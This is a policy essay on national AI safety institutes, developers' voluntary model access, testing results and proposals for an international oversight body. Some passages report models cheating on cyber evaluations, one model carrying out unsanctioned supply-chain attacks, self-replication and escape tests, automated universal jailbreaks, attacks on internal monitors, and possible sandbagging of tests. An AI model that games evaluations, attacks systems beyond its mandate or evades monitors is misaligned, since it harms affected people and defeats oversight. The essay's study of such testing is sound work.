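# What the record of national AI safety institutes shows about international oversight of AI

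## What are AI safety institutes, and what would an international body do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to block a release. The UK and the US announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others soon set up their own. Most depend on the goodwill of the companies whose products they examine. The institutes' record is relevant to whether states should delegate part of the oversight of AI to an international technical body, meaning an organisation that states create to inspect, test or report on a technology on their behalf. Delegation here means transferring a task or a power to a body that no single state controls.

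The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at their time. These models run assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, images and other data, and a single model can then draft a contract, find a bug in a program or explain a chemical reaction. For its 2023 summit, the UK government used a similar definition, quoted by the think tanks Demos and GovAI (2024): highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The frontier advances as the technology improves, so testers who study it need each new model as it appears, preferably before its public release. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead uses the term for highly capable models that could have dangerous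 abilities, which would also cover an older model if it was dangerous enough.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Until late 2023, the companies that built frontier models did nearly all the testing of them. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", because they did not always understand what their models could become capable of and competition gave them reasons to hurry. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), the institute's founding paper, says that companies' own tests followed no common standard and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. According to both documents, only governments can test for threats to national security, because that work requires very sensitive knowledge.

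If only states hold the secrets needed for national security tests, an international body would have to ask its members for them, and the members might refuse. Yet Sunak said in the same speech that AI does not respect borders and that the UK could not do this alone.

He also presented the institute as an alternative to early legislation. He argued that no one could write sensible laws for something governments did not yet fully understand, so the UK would build that understanding first. That choice helps explain why the institute was not given certain powers.

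### From a taskforce to a network

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different purpose. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April 2023 and modelled it on the one that had handled Covid vaccines. ("Foundation model" is another name for a large general-purpose model.) Safety was one of several aims, and the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* gives at least as much space to national capability, economic growth and the use of AI in public services as to safety.

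The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a minister told the UK Parliament, and on 2 November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over testing and safety research. The science department remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. So the UK put AI testing and AI promotion in separate bodies at the outset, though both still answered to the same ministers.

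The launch came on the last day of a summit at Bletchley Park. Every country present, including the US and China, signed a statement on the risks of AI and backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But only AI companies and what Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called "like-minded governments" agreed to test new models before release. Reporting has continued to involve more countries than testing.

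The US announced its institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2023) explained that the institute was part of its response to an executive order by President Biden. The institute's first strategy had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support coordination between institutions (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

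That strategy appeared in May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul. At the summit, ten countries and the EU declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans to link their institutes. The resulting Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, according to the think tank CEPA, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes.

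These bodies differ in how they were set up. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the UK and the US built theirs from scratch, whereas Singapore and the EU gave the work to bodies that they already had or were creating for other purposes. Some of the names have also changed. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and NIST's page for it now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The Network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, the name that NIST uses in its news releases.

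### What an institute can and cannot do

The UK founding paper lists the work that most institutes do in some form: they test models, carry out or fund research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It named four subjects for early tests:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in hacking or in making chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
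- the strength of safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests
- signs that people could lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

No single test settles any of these. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, describes three methods that the institute combines. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick estimate of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat use realistic scenarios to probe the model in depth. In a human uplift study, which resembles a randomised trial, people such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether it improved their performance. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments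 worry about, which is what a person can do with the model but not without it. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, and CEPA puts the total by 2026 at more than 30.

The institutes lack authority. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It also conceded that tests may miss the upper limits of what a model can do. Ilott and Leung likewise refuse to treat a test as a safety certificate, and note that the institute cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. The US centre, as NIST describes it, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations.

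Access is also voluntary, in that developers grant it by agreement and may lawfully refuse. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The main exception to all this is the EU AI Office, which can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

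### Designs for an international body

Proposals for an international body differ mainly in how much states would have to give up.

A scientific panel is the least demanding kind of international body. Its members review existing research and report what it establishes, and governments decide what to do. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the report that Bengio chairs follows that panel's approach closely. It draws on experts from 30 countries, the UN and the EU, summarises existing work and makes no policy recommendations. The UK institute supplied the report's secretariat. The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI. Such a panel is easy to join because it needs no access to unreleased models, but without that access it learns of a new danger only after somebody else has found and published it.

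A shared testing body would examine the models itself, on behalf of all its members. States could give it its own laboratory and staff, or divide the work among national institutes by region or type of risk, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests. The Network's joint testing exercises are a loose first step in this direction. The essay also lists obstacles: findings about a model may be commercial secrets or matters of national security, the institutes work under different legal mandates, and many countries lack the people to evaluate the newest systems.

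An inspectorate would go furthest, checking whether states and companies were keeping to a treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty might limit training or ban some systems outright. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), for example, calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Testing finished models would not be enough to police such a ban. Inspectors would probably need access to data centres and the records of training runs, and states would have to agree to this in advance.

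The institutes' record is most relevant to the shared testing body, because testing is what the institutes do. It is much less useful as a guide to an inspectorate, since no institute has yet had to check compliance with a treaty.

An international body's membership matters as well as its functions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of states that might write safety standards together. It rates the like-minded countries that signed the Seoul declaration high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rates a worldwide membership low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group built around the US and China scores in the middle on speed and legitimacy, and high on expertise. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern standards, but a testing body would face much the same choice because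 the states most able to run one quickly are too few to represent the rest.

### Burnham's call of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that states must agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. The UK institute had advised him that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them, though it was not certain of this (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

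Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, which the UK will host. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

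Only the third guardrail would need an institution, and Burnham did not say which. He offered other countries the UK institute's expertise and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards. That would share one national body's work but stop short of delegating authority to an international one. He also faces a political difficulty. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British plan needs both the US and China on board, but President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

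### Six yardsticks

The record of national institutes can support delegating work to a joint body in two ways. It can show that a joint body could do the work, or that national institutes have shortcomings that joint control would fix. Access, competence, effect and sharing mostly bear on whether a joint body could work, so good national results there strengthen the case for one. For independence and durability, it is mostly poor national results that give a reason to consider an international body. That inference is weaker, since a government that interferes with its own institute or underfunds it may treat an international one no better.

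- Access to models: it would favour delegation if developers gave foreign testers their models as early and as fully as they give them to their own government, and count against it if they refused or let the tester's nationality decide.
- Technical competence: serious flaws found by institutes in several countries would favour delegation, while skill that sits in one or two institutes, or rests on secrets that states keep to themselves, would count against it.
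- Effect on decisions: delegation looks better if developers fix flaws or delay releases on the word of a tester that cannot compel them, and worse if they act only when a national government stands behind the finding.
- Sharing between states: governments that pass each other unpublished and sensitive findings would favour delegation, and exchange that stops at public reports or the closest allies would count against it.
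- Independence from the host government: a government that bends its institute towards national advantage gives a reason for joint control, and an institute that goes on choosing its own tests and publishing unwelcome results takes some of that reason away.
- Durability: if institutes lose money, staff or purpose when governments change, that favours a body with a treaty under it, whereas institutes that come through such changes intact would count against the need for one.

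## How do the institutes get access to models before release?

Access is voluntary almost everywhere outside the EU, so institutes and developers have to agree on its terms. American companies sign agreements with CAISI, while the UK institute relies on the same companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share anything, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

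The terms of access limit what a test can find. A team that has a model for three days with its safeguards on will learn less than a team that has a version without safeguards for a month.

### From the agreement to the result

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, outlines the American terms. CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its public release and do research with the company. It may work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. One stated aim is to give the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI. An international body would have to offer companies different terms, since it could hardly promise to help one member compete with the others. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not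 released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Testers must also decide which models to ask for. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote about a year after its founding, says that the institute concentrates on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. One clue is the amount of computation used in training, which tends to rise with ability. The institute admits that this method could miss other dangerous systems. Testers will often know how much computation went into an unreleased model only if the developer tells them, so they need the developer's cooperation even to choose what to test.

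The UK institute tests some models before release and some afterwards. It would like to test more often: during training, when a model first outperforms the previous best; after a large update, such as a new tool for searching the web; and whenever outsiders find a way to make an existing model more capable. Testing during training would demand the most of developers, who would have to let the institute examine an unfinished model.

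Time before release is short, and the institute has piloted three tiers of testing to cope with that:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff try by hand to draw out more of the model's ability, and they devise new attacks on it.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model in depth, and researchers may run a human uplift study.

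A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a model that caused concern at every stage would take at least about a month to test. A developer that allows one week will get the light tests, which the institute describes as low in accuracy. In the autumn of 2026, UK testers went without new American models for 17 days after a White House request that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe. That would have been enough time for the first two tiers.

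The kind of access an institute gets matters as much as when it gets it. Through the same kind of interface that customers use, testers can reword their questions, adjust settings and build software around the model that lets it manage files or work through a problem in many steps. The AI Security Institute uses all these methods to look for the upper limit of a model's abilities. It also uses fine-tuning, extra training on a particular kind of task. For that, the developer must either offer a training service or hand over the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

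Safeguards also make testing harder, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still contain the knowledge. Testers who receive only the public version have to break its safeguards first, and if they fail, they cannot tell whether the knowledge is absent or hidden. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers also need the public version to find out how easily an attacker could get past its safeguards.

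NIST's announcement mentions neither weights nor internal documents. Such material could help testers if somebody manipulates a system to fail particular tests and look weaker than it is, which the UK institute says in *Early lessons* might one day happen. Records of how the company trained the model, for example, would give testers a way to check besides the tests themselves.

Much of what testers learn stays private. The UK institute withholds some results as sensitive. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models, but NIST did not list the models or say whether a developer can veto publication. An international body would need a clear rule on disclosure from the start, because each member state would want to know what it was entitled to see.

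In the UK, a developer that refuses to give access before release faces no legal consequences. MPs warn in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. Even a developer that gives testers access can release the model despite their findings.

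### How far developers kept their promises

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to a report published by the UK government. The AI Security Institute says that eleven countries joined the agreement and that the companies included Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

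The promise, as reported, did not specify a number of days, a version of the model or a penalty, so a company could share one model late and claim to have kept its word. Within months, Politico reported that the UK institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The House of Commons science committee expressed concern about these reports in 2024, according to Computer Weekly, but the MPs were repeating press reports, which are weaker evidence than a finding of their own. The institute wrote in *Early lessons* that it had by then carried out several pre-deployment tests. Both accounts can be true, and most likely some companies cooperated early and others did not.

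The US took a more formal route. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, its institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI entered agreements in May 2026. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that by June Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

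| Developer | Promise at Bletchley, 2023 | Agreement with the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named by the UK institute | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Named by the UK institute | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Named by the UK institute | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not among the four that the UK institute named | May 2026 |
| xAI | Not among the four that the UK institute named | May 2026 |
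| Meta | Named by the UK institute | Not signed by 24 June 2026 |

The table records commitments, but a company may share models without a formal agreement, so Google DeepMind's late date doesn't prove that it refused access before then. Meta shows the clearest gap, since it joined the Bletchley promise but was still outside the American scheme more than two and a half years later. The White House pressed Meta in public, which shows how a government can put pressure on a company that is free to refuse. Britain can do the same, but it has much less power to punish or reward an American firm.

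None of the five companies that had US agreements in May 2026 was Chinese. *Guardrails for growth* notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish the weights of their models, which anyone can download. An institute can examine such a model without permission, and more thoroughly than it can examine most American models. But it can't start until the day of release, when attackers can get the weights too and the developer can no longer recall them. An international body that relied on agreements like CAISI's would get little or no warning about these models unless China's government or companies took part.

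The most encouraging fact in this record for the case for delegation is that American companies, without a treaty, let a foreign government's testers see their unreleased models. But the arrangement depended on the US government's tolerance, as the interruption of autumn 2026 showed, and the foreign government was one of America's closest allies.

### What a private evaluator can see

Groups outside government also test these models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, access for independent evaluators, who test a model's safety and security, and access for cybersecurity specialists, who use models to defend systems. Most outside researchers have no special arrangement with a developer. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) treats access before release as one of several problems they face, along with the cost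 of using a model, changes between versions and the legal risk of reporting a flaw.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had far deeper access than that. It saw internal data from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of the speed of AI research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the published version, so the public has to trust part of METR's judgement without being able to check it.

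Anthropic showed some of its internal data to METR, a private organisation with no legal powers. This weakens one objection to an international body, that companies would show such data only to their own government. However, an international body, unlike METR, would have dozens of member states, and a company that fears helping its competitors would worry that any of those governments might pass the data to a domestic rival.

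### Does dependence on goodwill make testers soft?

An institute's standing depends on early access to models, which a developer can end without breaking any law. Staff who know this may soften a report's wording, hold back an awkward result or avoid a test that would delay a launch, even if nobody orders them to.

The UK institute's *Early lessons* lists "absence of conflicts of interest" among the strengths of outside evaluators, but also says that they help as "a constructive partner" to developers. These roles are in tension, because a partner that needs to be invited back has an interest in the outcome. Publication is a particular weak point, because readers who see only some of the results cannot tell whether the institute held back the rest for security or to spare a company embarrassment.

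There is no public proof that the institute has softened a finding, and so much of the material is private that there might be none even if it had. But its dependence on goodwill has already entered the debate over what Britain should legislate. In December 2026, officials feared that creating a new AI regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026).

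Supporters of voluntary access reply that testers get more through trust than they would through a law. A law has to define in advance what a company must provide, and the company can then provide only that, as late as the law allows and with its lawyers present. A willing company may hand over a model early, remove its safeguards and have its engineers explain strange results. Part of this reply has good support, since developers do give CAISI models with their safeguards removed under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data.

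Those examples all come from companies that had chosen to cooperate, but a legal duty is meant for companies that have not. Relying on trust had not brought Meta into the American scheme by June 2026. Legal duties and voluntary agreements can also work together. A statute could guarantee a minimum, such as access to a working model two weeks before release, and leave deeper access to agreement. The risk is that cooperative companies would then provide only the minimum. The main dispute is over how many would do so, which cannot be determined from the record of voluntary access.

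An international body would find both routes harder. It would start without a long-standing relationship with the companies, and its legal powers would be only as strong as the laws its members passed to back them.

### British proposals for a legal duty

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill that ministers were then drafting to address the risks frontier models pose to public safety. But in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

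Ministers kept their options open that autumn. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee's chair in a letter of 23 September that the government had "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, he said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer Breese consulted thought he was overstating the law. Even if Narayan was right, his argument did not cover models built in California, which the institute needs access to.

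On 12 October the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The changes were mainly meant to protect essential services and to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). An amendment followed on 19 October, but accounts of its reach differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to come. Smith (2026), in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those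 that refuse.

Smith explains that the clause would work through critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill. That would include foreign developers, but only once an essential service used their models, which usually happens after release. Unless the later regulations went further, the clause would do little to help the UK institute see a model before the public does.

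*Guardrails for growth* lists ten weaknesses in the British system. One is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and another is the lack of a power to halt deployment. A government could adopt either power without the other. The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, and it opened a call for evidence on how Britain could help to secure one in 2027.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making independent testing before release compulsory, saying Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had recently called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

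Smith cites GovAI research that bears on Reynolds's fear. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but the UK had no frontier AI law, and the figure for the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. The figures count releases to the public, so they do not show whether companies would stop cooperating with government testers. Still, they make some loss of access plausible and a general boycott unlikely.

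Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He and Reynolds disagree about how much developers want British customers. Reynolds also said that no one country could pass such a law on its own. If the risk is that a company will stay away from the one country that demands a test, that risk shrinks as more countries demand it together, and to that extent his argument supports a joint law. A joint law would still leave the problem of the US, where most of the companies concerned are based and whose government has already asked them once to keep their models from a foreign tester.

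## Has the testing changed anything?

Developers have fixed flaws that the UK and US institutes found in their safeguards. The tests have also given ministers and the public a better idea of what frontier models can do. But no institute is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release.

### Repairs by developers

When the US institute announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST.

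The best-documented repairs date from 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the US and UK institutes: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government researchers had found a range of previously unknown flaws and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic wrote that the findings helped it strengthen the tools it uses to prevent malicious use of its models.

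According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK team that does this work includes experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick AI systems. They look for weaknesses in a developer's defences and help to fix them. Each institute tested several versions of Anthropic's system. Repeated testing is useful because a fix may block only the reported attack and leave similar ones possible.

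NIST credited the tests with "concrete security improvements", but it referred readers to the companies' own posts for a description of them. The statements from both sides are therefore closer to one source than to four, and everyone involved benefits if the partnership looks successful. But the companies were admitting that outsiders had found weaknesses their own staff had missed, and a company has little reason to invent that. It is fairly safe to conclude that the tests found real flaws and that repairs followed. It is much harder to tell how serious the flaws were, or whether the companies would have responded as readily to the UK institute if their own government had not been testing alongside it.

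Safeguards have become harder to break, at least in some systems. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer a request that its safeguards should block. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as the other.

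The institute's tests may have contributed to this, but developers also have their own security teams and their own reasons to avoid a scandal. A comparison of two models can't separate these causes. The strength of safeguards also varied between models, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to break a system's safeguards are a less useful measure of safety once software can do the same work.

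More recently, the institute has begun testing defences that customers never see. In July 2026 it published early lessons from test attacks on the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. A tester with only the public version of a model could hardly give its developer this kind of help.

There is no official total of flaws fixed. The British science department, DSIT (2026), reports that by the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff and had secured access agreements with the major developers. These figures measure the institute's work, but the department's performance report gives no number of flaws found or fixed. It lists publishing the Trends Report as a key achievement of the year.

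### What the public has learned

The Trends Report was the institute's first public analysis of its results over time. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that it covers two years of tests on more than 30 models, most of them large language models. Because the results are aggregated, they show overall trends but not which company has the weakest safeguards.

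AI models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The table shows these figures with two other trends the institute measured.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (2023) | About 50% (2025) |
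| Success on self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Lag of leading open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

The self-replication tests measure abilities that a model would need to copy itself and escape human control. A high score means that a model can do such things in a controlled experiment, not that models have tried to escape. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that no model in these tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

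In 2026 the institute published more about individual models. Its cyber tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which an AI agent must find information hidden in a computer system, and longer simulations of attacks with many steps. In the spring, seven models attempted attacks on two simulated networks the institute had built. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did significantly better on the multi-step simulations than earlier models had, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish. On a narrower set of tasks, the institute found that the length of task models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster.

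Some of these results were unwelcome to the companies. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models did. This happened in simulations, though agents in a real test by the institute had acted against real people and organisations that July. The institute named the model and its developer, where a tester afraid of losing access might have kept the result private. This is some evidence against the worry that depending on companies' goodwill makes testers lenient.

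Test scores can overstate or understate what models can do. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate scores because a model that gets the answer through an illegitimate shortcut may receive credit for a skill it never used. Standard tests also cap how much computation an agent may use, which can make models look less capable than they are. The institute found that raising the caps changed both the measured level of ability and the apparent speed of progress. Neither problem is likely to explain away the rise from 9% to 50%, but both make small differences between models less reliable.

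The finding on open-weight models may be the most important one for policy. The institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer can repair a closed model for all its users at once, but not an open one that people have already downloaded. So if the institute helps to block a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, attackers may be able to get a similar ability from an open one within about half a year. That leaves some time to fix vulnerable software, which is a good reason to test early. But an international body that could reach only the makers of closed models would delay attackers' access to such abilities by only a matter of months.

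### Advice to governments

The institute's most prominent intervention in British politics was a four-page letter. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026 to brief him on the growing risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They saw serious weaknesses in today's safety methods and "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be good enough for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" about their overall warning that AI could outgrow human oversight.

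The point about self-improvement depends on how companies develop their models, which an outsider could not learn just by testing finished products. The institute could advise on it because it also studies the field and talks to developers. An international body that only ran tests would be less useful to the governments it served.

The next day Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he read out the directors' conclusion and warned the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could start to do serious harm. He added that the outlook was not "all doom", but that the world couldn't wait until the G20 summit of November 2027 to act. He also wrote to the committee that day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). He announced a new Cabinet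 committee on AI, which he will chair, and had the institute's letter published, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

The letter clearly shaped what Burnham told Parliament, but its effect on policy is less certain because he had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for a package that included testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. The institute probably strengthened the prime minister's case for a policy he was already pursuing.

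Another case is the UK institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026. That month Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said later in the month that the evaluation had shown the model could exploit security weaknesses and that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She planned to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

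This interest from abroad supports the case for a shared testing body, since it suggests that governments want evidence they can't easily produce themselves. It also shows how much of the expertise is concentrated in Britain. For now, those governments can get some of what they need by working with Britain, without delegating anything to a new organisation.

### Has a test ever stopped a release?

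A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, so that risks could be identified in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither the minister's statement nor the institute's published work gives an example of a developer cancelling or postponing a launch because of a finding.

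Governments have gone further than their institutes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. CAISI is part of the same department, but its voluntary agreements give it no power to order either step. These cases show that a state can hold back a model when it wants to, but they are poor evidence that a tester without such a state behind it could do the same.

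Even a proposal to make testing compulsory in the US would change little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. An international body with the same rule and too few staff would have very little influence.

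The tests may have been useful even though no release was stopped. Perhaps no model was dangerous enough to justify a delay, or a company quietly postponed a launch while it fixed its model. Stopping a release also requires some agreement on how bad a test result has to be. Early on, the AI Security Institute wanted to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that indicate a potentially severe risk and should trigger action. It hoped to define in advance which test results would cross them, but described this as a longer-term ambition.

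Without thresholds, a developer and a tester can agree on every result and still disagree about whether to release the model. A simple rule against releasing any system with a known vulnerability wouldn't work, because the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. States that wanted an international body to block the release of dangerous models would first have to agree on thresholds, and the national institutes have not yet given them a tested set to copy.

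### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". Nobody can directly count any attacks this prevents.

Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the developer did and used it to cause serious harm, and if no other flaw or model would have served just as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attacker finding the flaw first is one in ten, the chance that the attacker then uses it in a serious attack that succeeds is one in twenty, and the chance that no substitute was available is one in two. The chance that the repair prevented an attack is the product of the three, or one in 400.

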